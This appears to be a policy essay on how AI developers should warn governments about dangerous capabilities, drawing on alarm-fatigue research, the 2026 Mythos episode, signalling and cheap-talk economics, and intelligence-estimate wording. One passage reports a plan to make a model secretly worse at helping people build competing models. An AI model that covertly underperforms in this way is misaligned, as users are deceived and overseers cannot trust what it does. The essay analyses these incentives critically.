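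Bonafide and colleagues (2015) used video to time nurses' responses to alarms in a children's hospital. At least 87% of alarms in intensive care, and 99% on an ordinary ward, needed no action. The more of these alarms a nurse had been exposed to in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one.

These results may reflect both distrust and overload, since the alarms were numerous and mostly useless. A nurse with a very sick patient may also have more alarms and less time to answer them. Still, a delay that builds up within two hours looks more like overload than a considered loss of trust.

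The closest parallel in AI is the software maintainers who received thousands of reports of AI-found flaws in 2026. Even if most of those reports were accurate, there could be too many for a small team to read. A minister who hears from AI companies a few times a year is in a very different position, so hospital research is a poor guide to how they will react.

### When nothing can be done

Warnings can wear people out by making them feel helpless, even when the warnings are few and none is a false alarm. Witte and Allen (2000) combined many studies of frightening health messages and found that the messages changed behaviour most when they also convinced people that they could do something effective. Frightening messages that left people feeling powerless produced the most denial and avoidance.

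Bushfires are a useful comparison for AI because people hear about the danger for months, while a tornado warning gives them minutes. Mackie measured warning fatigue over the fire season from November 2011 to April 2012 and expected it to rise as warnings accumulated. According to Bushfire CRC's summary of the research, *Warning fatigue is not a myth*, fatigue was highest at the start of the season and then fell.

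Mackie suggests that news stories during the winter had tired people before the official warnings began. The survey did not test this explanation directly, and people may instead have become more attentive as fires became more likely. If Mackie is right, years of headlines about AI danger that gave officials nothing to do could tire them before a developer sends its first specific warning.

### The colour-coded terror alert

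The terrorism warning system that the United States introduced in March 2002, after the September 2001 attacks, had all three problems. Its five levels, from lowest to highest, were green, blue, yellow, orange and red. The national level never fell below yellow, and it rose to orange several times in the first two years. Officials used red only once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain. Air travel then stayed at orange until the system ended in 2011.

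The alert colour hardly ever changed, so it gave people little new information, and it came with few instructions for ordinary citizens. Responding was also expensive. The US Conference of Mayors estimated in March 2003 that cities were spending about $70 million a week on extra security during the war in Iraq and the orange alert. When no attack followed an alert, the public could not tell whether the precautions had worked or there had been no plot.

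A government task force reported in 2009 that the public was at best indifferent to the system and at worst lacked confidence in it. The task force thought the system worked better for police and industry, who received more detail. In April 2011, the Department of Homeland Security replaced it with alerts that described a threat, told people what to do and expired on a set date. The new alerts had only two levels, "elevated" and "imminent".

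The new system had the opposite problem. By December 2015 the department had not issued any alerts, because no threat had met the standard. It then added "bulletins" for more general dangers. Officials still needed a way to give strategic warning, even though the old system had done it badly.

### The price of being wrong

Fear of crying wolf can stop people from giving a warning at all. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, including local policymakers, AI researchers and legal experts. People were reluctant to warn about large but unlikely dangers because they expected others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasted resources if nothing happened. They were more reluctant when they would be the only one warning and when they lacked objective evidence.

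The studies concern the blame that people expect, which may be worse than the blame they would get. But a leader can lose influence this way, as Elazar did after Israel's costly mobilisation in May 1973. A developer with a surprising early test result meets both conditions that make people hesitate, since no other company has the model and the evidence is still uncertain.

The best-known false alarm in AI concerns GPT-2, a model OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could write a few plausible paragraphs, and OpenAI at first released only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It also urged governments to track AI's abilities and effects more systematically. Critics accused OpenAI of hype. In August, two computer science graduates published their own copy of the full model, made with about $50,000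 of computing. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was wrong about that model, or at least nobody has shown that GPT-2 did much harm. It was more accurate as a strategic warning, because criminals and propagandists later used more capable models to write scams and false news. OpenAI had described the staged release as an experiment and a precaution, but many people remember only the claim that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. Several people who worked on it, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later founded Anthropic, so the episode can affect the credibility of both companies.

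### The alarms of 2026

Between April and early December 2026, governments and companies issued at least six prominent public alarms about AI. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, then called in early June for AI developers worldwide to slow down. The Five Eyes statement came on 22 June, a joint industry letter on 27 August, and the British and American notices on hacking and encryption in the first two days of December.

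The Five Eyes agencies predicted that leading models would "exceed current industry expectations" and transform attack and defence within months, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026). They told company boards to make sure their defences would work in a real incident. In the August letter, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become more frequent and more complicated in the coming months. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that the signatories asked organisations to make defence "an immediate leadership priority" and asked AI companies to give access, money and training to those who protect critical infrastructure.

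Whether these were false alarms depends on the definition, as it does with tornadoes. The Zero Energy results in December supported the Five Eyes' prediction about what models would be able to do, but in November experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the surge in software repairs. Readers would call the June statement correct if they took it as a forecast of better models, but not if they expected a wave of break-ins within six months. The letter is even harder to score because it gave no number of attacks and no date. People who issue a warning that nobody can score may avoid embarrassment, but they can't gain credibility from it.

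No published study has measured whether officials are tiring of AI warnings. Senior officials' actions in 2026 suggest that they are not. They called in the heads of large banks in April, restricted models in June and sped up the switch to new encryption methods in December. By contrast, nobody has traced a clear government decision to the biology notices of 2025. But the later warnings came with stronger evidence of a more immediate danger, which could have outweighed any fatigue.

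Better evidence would compare responses to warnings of similar strength. An agency could record when each warning arrived, when someone with authority read it, when they made a decision and how many of the recommended steps they completed. If officials took much longer to decide on the fifth warning than on the second, and the staff had no greater backlog, fatigue would be a likely cause. Surveys like Mackie's, repeated every few months, could show whether officials distrust the warnings, have too many to read or see nothing useful to do.

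Experiments are also possible with routine notices. A body such as the NCSC could send different versions to randomly chosen organisations, then scan their public systems to see which version led to faster repairs.

### Remedies with some evidence behind them

Stating the probability of the danger has the strongest experimental support. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* describes an experiment in which people could pay to avoid the risk of a loss. Probabilities were better at persuading them to take unusual precautions, although firm recommendations were better at persuading them to carry on as usual. Firm calls for precautions suffered more from the cry-wolf effect because they implied unwarranted certainty. Forecasts that included both a probability and a recommendation had most of the benefits of each.

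Giving only a probability can backfire when that probability is low. In earlier road-salting experiments by LeClerc, the chance of freezing was sometimes only about 17% to 23%, but salting was still the cheaper choice. Students who saw that chance salted less often than those who saw only a temperature forecast. Many capability warnings concern an unlikely but very harmful event, so a developer should explain why a 20% chance justifies the action it recommends. Students in these experiments made dozens of decisions with quick feedback, which officials rarely get.

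Explaining a false warning can limit the damage it does. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note by Mackie, advises agencies to explain both false alarms and near misses, and reports that people who understand why a warning was false usually respond just as well to the next one. After a quiet few months, a developer could report how many of the flaws it warned about were real and how many of the real ones were fixed in time. It would need to support this with tests on the old software. Otherwise, it could claim every quiet period as a success.

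Warnings also need a clear end. On 13 January 2018, an official in Hawaii mistakenly sent the public an alert about an incoming ballistic missile. The state's emergency agency corrected it on Twitter within minutes, but took 38 minutes to correct it on people's phones, where most had seen the alert. A study described by UCI News found that some people did not know whether to believe the tweets and some remained unusually anxious for at least two days. A developer that withdraws a warning should tell everyone who received it, through the same channel and under the same name. An expiry date, like those on the terror alerts after 2011, also makes the sender decide whether the danger still exists.

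Sending fewer alerts can work if the sender removes the least useful ones. At Boston Medical Center, Whalen and colleagues (2014) switched off audible heart-monitor alarms that rarely needed a response and gave the rest a higher priority. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from about 88,000 a week to 10,000, and staff reported no harm to patients, though a trial on one unit could easily miss a rare accident. A developer could put minor improvements in a regular report and save separate messages for results that call for a decision. Each warning level would have to correspond to a different action, and the developer would have to use the lower levels too, unlike US officials, who never set the national terror alert to its two lowest levels, green and blue.

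## Why should a government believe a company that gains from looking powerful?

Officials may doubt a developer's motives even if it sends few alerts and puts a probability on each one. By warning that a model is dangerous, the developer also signals to customers and investors that the model is powerful, which gives it a reason to exaggerate. But if it expects an honest report to bring restrictions, it has a reason to play the danger down. Officials who don't know which motive is stronger cannot correct for the bias by discounting everything the company tells them.

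### The case that warnings are marketing

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending public rules to serve a private interest. Sacks also blamed the company for a wave of state AI laws that he said was damaging startups.

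Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, the chief executive replied more fully in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, was written to spare companies with revenue below $500 million. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company had given up revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", though his firm owns a stake in it (Fortune, 2025).

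The revenue limit is a good answer to the charge about startups, but a weaker one to the broader suspicion that Anthropic wants rules that suit it, because a safety law costs least for a large company that already does most of what the law requires. Amodei has since asked for binding rules modelled on those for aircraft. In July 2026 Anthropic was the most prominent company missing from an industry letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Amodei replied that he had "never advocated" banning them, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

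After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, critics focused on sales and investment. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the announcement "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to telling people a bomb was about to fall on them and then offering to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million" (full remark in Shopifreaks, *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos*, 2026). Altman runs Anthropic's closest rival, but people without that interest made similar complaints. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, told Mashable that Anthropic had used "purposely vague language" and that withholding the model stopped experts from checking the company's claims. The security researcher Bruce Schneier argued in an interview, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, that many smaller models were just as capable.

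Others objected to the timing. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, noted that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the alarm, and that two months later the company added some safeguards and put the model on sale. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) observed that in June Anthropic called for a worldwide slowdown days after it reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation approaching $1 trillion.

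The analyst Ben Thompson made the most careful version of the case in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*. He thinks that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe their warnings, and that this makes the warnings commercially effective. He called the constant match between safety and profit "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". When the company released Fable 5, for example, it began keeping all customers' data for 30 days, including that of businesses whose data it had promised not to store. It gave safety as the reason, but such data is also extremely valuable for training. It also planned to make Fable secretly worse at helping people build competing models, and dropped the secrecy after protests.

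The critics are right that Anthropic gained from the attention, but this does not make its claims false. UK AISI's tests and Mozilla's repairs to Firefox confirmed that Mythos Preview had new and real hacking abilities. The critics' narrower objections have held up better, and they show that some of the public alarm went beyond the evidence. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus pointed out that a test had run with sandboxing, a standard protection, switched off, and that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work.

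### Reasons to keep quiet

A company can also lose a lot by telling the government what its model can do. Mowshowitz's *AI #173* recounts that the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic followed a report from Amazon that someone had got around Fable's safeguards. After that, every developer knew that one unfavourable report could take a product off the market.

Customers push companies in the same direction. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* described Anthropic loosening its safeguards after users complained about refusals. The updated models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often. OpenAI and Anthropic were then preparing to sell shares, so they had to convince investors that their products would keep selling and regulators that those products were under control.

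Competition makes the problem worse. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explained that everyone may be safer if all companies slow down together, but a company that slows down alone falls behind. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition acknowledging this pressure. The government has not made candour easier. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

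A company's lobbying helps test both theories. A company that issued warnings to get rules imposed should welcome those rules. But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, had criticised OpenAI for trying to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. This is evidence against the regulatory-capture theory in OpenAI's case. Such lobbying is consistent with a company that talks willingly about danger in general but doesn't want outsiders examining its own models.

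A company gains when people believe its model can do more than any other, and loses when they conclude the company should delay it. These two incentives often affect different parts of a warning, so officials have most reason to doubt claims about how impressive the model is and claims that the company's own safeguards have dealt with the danger.

### When talk is cheap

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, showed that such messages can still be informative, but they become vaguer the more the sender's and receiver's interests differ.

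Suppose danger runs from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and a developer always wants the government to react as if the danger were 10 points higher than it is. If officials believed its figures, it would add 10. They would learn to subtract 10, so it would add 20, and exact figures would soon mean nothing. In the simplest version of this model, the developer can credibly convey at most whether the danger is "low" (below 30) or "high" (above 30). Officials react to these messages as if the danger were 15 or 65, the middle of each range. A developer whose AI system is exactly at 30 would like them to react as if it were at 40. Since 40 is equally far from 15 and 65, the developer gains nothing by switching messages.

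If the developer wanted only 5 extra points, it could credibly use three messages instead of two, but if it wanted 25 or more, nothing it said would be informative. So a precise but uncheckable figure from a company with a stake in the outcome deserves roughly as much weight as the word "high" or "low". A developer's unsupported word is even less useful to real officials because, unlike officials in the model, they don't know which way the developer is biased or by how much.

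### How much should a warning change an official's mind?

How much a government should believe a warning depends on how often the company would send the same warning if nothing had happened. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has made a dangerous jump, and the company would warn of a real jump 90% of the time. If it would also warn 60% of the time when there was no jump, then in 1,000 such cases it would send 90 true warnings and 540 false ones. A warning would raise the official's estimate only to about 14% (90 out of 630). If the company would send a false warning only 10% of the time, it would send 90 true warnings and 90 false ones, and the estimate would rise to 50%.

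The table adds a company that fears restrictions. It reports only 30% of real jumps and almost never gives a false alarm.

| Company | Warns if there is a jump | Warns if there is no jump | Official's belief after a warning | Official's belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerates | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| Careful | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| Fears restrictions | 30% | 1% | 77% | 7% |

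The fearful company's warning is the most convincing in the table, because the company would rarely speak up without a strong reason. Its silence is very weak evidence, lowering the official's belief only from 10% to 7%. An official who mistakes a fearful company for a careful one will react too little to its warnings and feel too safe when it is quiet.

If a second careful company, working independently, also warns of the jump, the government's confidence that the jump is real rises from 50% to 90%. Warnings from two companies that exaggerate would together raise it only to 20%.

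Two companies' warnings are independent if a false alarm by one makes a false alarm by the other no more likely. This is hard to achieve in a small industry. The companies might use the same flawed test, train their models on the same leaked answers or hire the same contractor to judge the results. One might hear of the other's warning and interpret its own ambiguous data differently, or both might be about to sell shares. If the second company repeated half of the first one's false alarms, its agreement would raise belief in the warning to only 64%, not 90%. An official should ask when each company reached its conclusion, what it knew of the other's work and whether the tests had anything in common. Anthropic and OpenAI reported that they had found their cryptographic weaknesses separately, and dated records could confirm this.

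### Advice against the adviser's interest

The fearful company in the table illustrates a result from the political scientist Randall Calvert. *The Value of Biased Information* (1985) showed that a decision-maker can sensibly prefer an adviser with a known bias. The decision-maker learns little from advice that matches the bias, but advice against it must rest on evidence strong enough to overcome the bias, so it can change the decision.

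Sceptics are useful to a government when a company gains from looking powerful. Thompson sympathises with those who call Anthropic's statements scaremongering, but still accepted that its cautious release of Mythos was justified. Schneier had dismissed the alarm over Mythos in April, so his second-hand report in December that an encryption standard had been broken deserved more attention than the same report from somebody who is always alarmed.

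OpenAI's behaviour in September 2026 is weaker evidence of the same kind. It initially limited GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, although in April Altman had mocked Anthropic for limiting access to a dangerous model and promised that OpenAI would favour wider release. OpenAI had some reason to avoid a policy its chief executive had ridiculed, but it may also have noticed how much attention the policy had brought Anthropic.

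That ambiguity is the main difficulty in applying Calvert's idea to AI companies. A company's request to restrict its own product may serve its interest, even though it looks like advice against it, if the restriction would also hold back a rival that is about to catch up. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argued that limited releases and export controls could concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies, so a company may gain from such a system even if a restriction reduces its sales.

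### Costly signals

A company can also support its word with an action. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence asked how employers could recognise able workers when everyone claims to be able. In his example, an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able one is worth 1. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with a certain degree and 1 to everyone else, and earning the degree takes effort equivalent to 0.75 in pay for able workers and 1.5 for others. Only able workers will study for it, because for the others the effort outweighs the extra pay. Employers can therefore use the degree to identify able workers, even if it teaches them nothing.

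An expensive action therefore makes a company's warning more credible only if it costs a dishonest company more than an honest one, or benefits the dishonest one less. A lavish safety conference costs every company about the same, so hosting one is little evidence of honesty.

The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways leaders can make threats credible (*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, 1997). They can sink costs by spending something they cannot get back, as when they mobilise troops. They can also tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, as when they make a public commitment that voters would punish them for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, though this carries a greater risk of war. A developer sinks costs if it gives up sales while others check its model. It ties its hands if it signs a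 contract that imposes a heavy penalty for releasing the model before an outside body approves.

### The November 2026 delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next generation of models by at least six weeks. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) explained that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. Some headlines wrongly called this a release delay. Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

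| Measure | Main cost to Anthropic | Who else could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts at least six weeks late | The next generation may arrive later | Rivals, who get time to catch up |
| General release of new frontier models paused | Sales lost immediately | Rivals with similar products; potential victims of misuse |
| More than 100 technical staff move to safety and security work | Slower work on capabilities | The public, and customers who want safer models |
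| 14-day wait before a more advanced model may help build its successors | A short delay after each advance | Rivals; safety researchers, who can see how such a rule works |

Amodei argued that six weeks was "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week standstill would use up nearly half its lead. But research continued during the delay, and Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, noted that the models already on sale stayed available. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and thought this slightly too low. That is an estimate of the benefit to the world rather than of Anthropic's loss, but it suggests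 that the company gave up much less than six weeks of progress.

Investors did not seem to expect the delay to be expensive. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This doesn't prove that the delay cost Anthropic nothing, because investors may also have been excited by rumours over the weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

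Anthropic also had something to gain. Prominent safety researchers had recently broken with the company, more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and it was asking Congress for a law that would slow its competitors as well as itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), written by its chief executive, says the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says this was sometimes true and sometimes not, and that outside pressure had sometimes left the company little choice.

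The pause in releases was probably a stronger signal than the late start to pretraining, because the company lost sales at once. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quoted Amodei describing "costly delays" to both commercial release and internal use. By Spence's standard, a company that really feared its models would find such delays easier to bear than one that only wanted to look responsible, because it would expect to avoid a disaster. But a company whose safeguards were late, or whose new data centre was not ready, could announce the same delay at almost no extra cost. An evaluator who had seen the original schedule could rule out those explanations.

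None of these measures bound Anthropic very tightly. The company promised to extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, but it will decide for itself whether it is satisfied. It has also loosened a similar promise before. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* (2026), it revised its safety policy early in the year so that it would not have to delay a dangerous model once it no longer believed it had a significant lead.

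The 14-day wait shows how far Anthropic would go alone. Amodei proposed that the law require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. A sincere company would choose a shorter wait for itself if it feared falling behind, but so would an insincere one that wanted credit for a small sacrifice. The programmer Jeremy Howard had suggested a much harder test in June, in a post reproduced by Willison (2026). Howard, who opposes slowing AI down, argued that a company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research while letting everyone else use it. This would be very hard to fake because it would directly help competitors. But it would also put a dangerous model in many more hands, so a company could refuse for honest reasons.

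The delay is evidence of how cautious Anthropic is in general, but it gives a government weighing a particular warning almost no information about what any one model can do. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay, and he did not connect it to a capability jump.

### When silence gives a company away

Companies have much less room to mislead officials who can check their claims. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analysed a seller who may withhold facts about a product but cannot lie about them. Buyers who understand this assume the worst about whatever the seller leaves out.

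Suppose a model's danger score can be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, all equally likely, and every company wants its model to look safe. A company with a score of 0 will publish it. Officials then know that a silent company has one of the other four scores, which average 62.5. Staying silent would therefore make a model that scored 25 look more dangerous than it is, so its company publishes too. The same reasoning applies at 50 and then at 75, until only a company with a score of 100 stays silent, and officials can infer its score.

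If a company that wants to look powerful announces an astonishing ability but lets nobody test it, even in confidence, officials should suspect that the ability is weaker than claimed. Khlaaf's complaint about Mythos would have been very strong if UK AISI had not tested the model.

Milgrom's result depends on officials knowing that the company has a score to hide. If there is an even chance that it never ran the test, companies that scored 75 or 100 can stay silent and pass for companies with nothing to report, and officials would estimate a silent company's danger at about 61. Requiring companies to list every test they had run, without the results, would prevent most of this concealment. Companies also have honest reasons not to publish, such as keeping the details of an attack from criminals, but these don't justify withholding a confidential report from an agency that can protect it.

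### Evidence that does not depend on trust

A government can check a developer's claim most directly by replicating the result itself. When UK AISI runs a model against its own network, officials can see what the model does without judging the company's character. The developer has to provide little more than access and some staff time. Giving up so little would be a poor signal in Spence's sense, but that hardly matters when the testers can observe the result themselves. The developer still decides which version of the model they get and for how long, and four days with GPT-6.2 Astra left little time for follow-up questions. Other governments and the owners of vulnerable networks also benefit if the institute shares its findings.

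In mathematics, a government needs to rely on the developer even less. In September 2026 OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open questions. If a developer writes such a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a small program can check that each step follows. A reader then needs only to trust that program and confirm that the formal statement means what the developer claims. The check does not show how much people helped, how many attempts failed or how much computing the model used, all of which affect how soon a rival could do the same.

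A developer can sometimes prove a dangerous ability without revealing the method. If it claims to have broken a cipher, an agency can encrypt a random message with a new key and ask the developer to recover the message, which would be almost impossible to guess. This test does not work for a weakness that reduces the computation an attack needs, but not by enough to make the attack practical. The developer may still be able to demonstrate such a weakness on a smaller version of the cipher.

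Many important claims, such as how much a model speeds up research, cannot be checked with a single test. To check them, outsiders need to see how the company works. In September, Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators with access similar to that of employees. By the end of November, these included METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Evaluators inside a company are better placed than visiting testers to notice results that nobody planned to show them, which makes it harder for the company to conceal those results by staying silent.

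This access is risky for a company because the evaluators might leak secrets or reach embarrassing conclusions. Evaluators get information and influence that their competitors lack, which makes them partly dependent on staying welcome. Readers outside the company also see only part of what evaluators find, as with METR's redacted October study of research at Anthropic. An official would have more reason to trust such a study if the evaluator could send the full text to a government agency and the company could not end the arrangement after an unfavorable report.

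Amodei has proposed requiring all frontier companies to have embedded evaluators, and Lifland supports the idea. A company that obeyed such a law would earn no credit for openness, because it would have no choice. Officials would still learn more than they do now, since the law would also cover the companies least likely to volunteer. But if one evaluator worked inside several companies, officials would have to be careful about counting its findings as independent confirmation.

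A scored record of past warnings takes a company almost no effort to keep and becomes more useful over time. Much of its value comes from the times the company did not warn. Suppose an official thinks a company is equally likely to be the careful one or the exaggerating one in the earlier table, and the company then releases three ordinary models without warning about any of them. The careful company would do this 73% of the time (0.9³) and the exaggerating one only 6% of the time (0.4³), so the official can now be about 92% confident that the company is careful. That gives the official much more reason to believe the company's next warning.

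Someone other than the company has to keep the record, with dates and definitions fixed in advance, or each side will remember it differently. Even an accurate record can mislead. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) showed that a sender with hostile aims may tell the truth for a long time to build a reputation, then exploit that reputation with one valuable lie. An AI company could do something similar without being hostile, by reporting honestly on a series of ordinary models and then keeping quiet about the one whose disclosure would hurt it most.

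## What should a capability warning say?

A capability warning should tell an official what has changed, how sure the developer is, and what to decide by when. Take again the invented Californian developer whose unreleased model can break into company networks. On 7 December 2026, it could send CAISI either of the following messages. This is a vague version:

> Recent testing of our next model shows a significant leap in cyber capability, with potentially serious consequences for critical infrastructure. We are still evaluating the model, and our results should be interpreted with caution, but there is a real possibility that sophisticated actors could misuse models of this kind in the coming months. We have put strong safeguards in place, but other developers are likely to reach similar capabilities before long. Government and industry need to strengthen their defences while there is still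 time. We would welcome the chance to discuss these findings with your agency soon.

This is a specific one:

> We think our unreleased model K4 can break into well-protected companies unaided. It beat our two hardest test networks in 9 of 12 runs. K3 never did, and our staff had predicted at most two successes. Nobody was defending the networks, so we put K4's chance of beating a live security team at only 60%. Two of our seven testers put it at 25%. The evidence is thin, and a test on your network could change our estimate. A novice could use K4 on the day they got access. Our best guess is that a rival will match it by April. We ask you to decide by 18 December whether to test K4 before our staff start using it on 4 January. If it fails ten runs, we will withdraw this warning. We are raising money, so it helps us to seem powerful, and restrictions would hurt us.

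Both could be honest, and they are of similar length. The table compares them on the ten parts that a warning needs.

| Part | Vague version | Specific version |
|---|---|---|
| The claim in one sentence | "A significant leap in cyber capability" | K4 can break into well-protected companies unaided |
| What changed, and against what expectation | Missing | Nine successes; K3 had none, and staff predicted two at most |
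| The test, and what it could miss | "Interpreted with caution" | Two networks with nobody defending them |
| Probability and confidence | "A real possibility" | 60%, on thin evidence |
| Who could use the ability, and how soon | "Sophisticated actors", "in the months ahead" | A novice, the same day |
| When others may reach it | "Before long" | April, as a best guess |
| The decision and its deadline | "Act decisively" | Whether to test K4, by 18 December |
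| What would withdraw the warning | Missing | Ten failed runs |
| The company's interests | Missing | It is raising money and fears restrictions |
| Internal dissent | Missing | Two of seven testers say 25% |

### The claim, the change and the test

The first sentence should say what the model can do, because officials who pass the warning on may repeat only that sentence. In *Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, tells analysts to put a clear main message up front. The claim should also be specific. "A significant leap in cyber capability" could mean that the model attacks power stations or that it writes safer software. In 1941, Walter Short, the Army commander in Hawaii, received a war warning and prepared for sabotage, but Japan attacked from the air. An official who reads that K4 can break into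 companies' computer systems is much less likely to prepare for the wrong danger.

Nine successes in twelve runs mean little to someone who does not know how earlier models did. ODNI asks analysts to explain how each major judgement differs from previous ones, and a developer can do the same in a sentence. The comparison with K3 shows that the model improved, and the staff's prediction, if they wrote it down before the test, shows that the improvement surprised them.

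The developer should also name whatever is most likely to make the result misleading. For K4, this is the lack of defenders. Advice to interpret results "with caution" applies to every test, so it does not help an official judge this one. Smaller weaknesses can go in an annex, including any that might make the model look less capable than it is, such as a limit on computing power.

A warning should make facts, judgements and guesses easy to tell apart. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's estimates office for most of the 1950s and 1960s, gave the example of an officer looking at aerial photographs of a new airfield. The officer reports that it has a 10,000-foot runway, that it is almost certainly military, and that its owners will probably lengthen the runway. The runway is visible in the photographs, and the aircraft parked there are good evidence of military use, but the owners may not yet have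 decided whether to extend it. In the K4 warning, the nine successes are a fact, the 60% is a judgement based on evidence, and the April date is a guess, which the developer labels as such.

### Why probability words fail

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was "a serious possibility". Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

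Kent and a colleague drew up a scale that tied words to numbers. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75%, and "probably not" about 30%, each with a margin on either side. They wanted to keep "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and never to strengthen it with a word like "serious". Other colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought the scale gave language a bogus precision, and he gave up trying to get it adopted. He admitted that the poets had one very good argument, that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer chooses the words.

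Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a CIA survey from the same period, found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

More official scales have appeared since then, but they haven't solved the problem. A 90% chance was "almost certain" on Kent's scale but is "very likely" on ODNI's. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) found that readers understood the official word lists of the UN's climate panel, the US National Intelligence Council and British Defence Intelligence less well than lists based on evidence about how people use the terms. A better list helps, but an official who receives an urgent message may not have any list to hand.

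Probability words are especially risky in capability warnings, because it is often worth acting even when the danger is improbable. The power company in the earlier example should check its backups if the chance of a real attack is above 5%, but ODNI calls a chance between 5% and 20% "very unlikely", which sounds like advice to do nothing. ODNI's term "unlikely" covers everything from 20% to 45%, so an official who reads it cannot tell whether to take a precaution that is worthwhile only above 30%.

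### Do numbers suggest false precision?

Many intelligence professionals object that a numerical probability implies more knowledge than anyone has. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested whether numbers mislead readers. They asked people recruited online and national security officials, most of them American military officers, to judge invented proposals, such as a raid to rescue hostages. Some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be in a certain compound, and others read that there was a 65% chance.

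Officials who saw numbers were no keener to act than those who saw words, which is evidence against the idea that numbers create a false sense of certainty. In one group of 199 officials, average support for the raid on a seven-point scale was 5.3 with words and 4.5 with numbers, while support for waiting for more information was 3.1 with words and 4.1 with numbers. In another group of 208 officials, who judged three kinds of proposal, overall support for action was only 0.1 points lower with numbers, a difference that could easily be chance.

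The results are good evidence that numbers don't make officials rash, but weaker evidence that numbers make them cautious. They also don't show whether the officials made better decisions. In the experiment, caution meant not sending soldiers on a raid. For an official who receives a capability warning, caution could mean taking precautions or waiting for another test, so the developer should say which it recommends.

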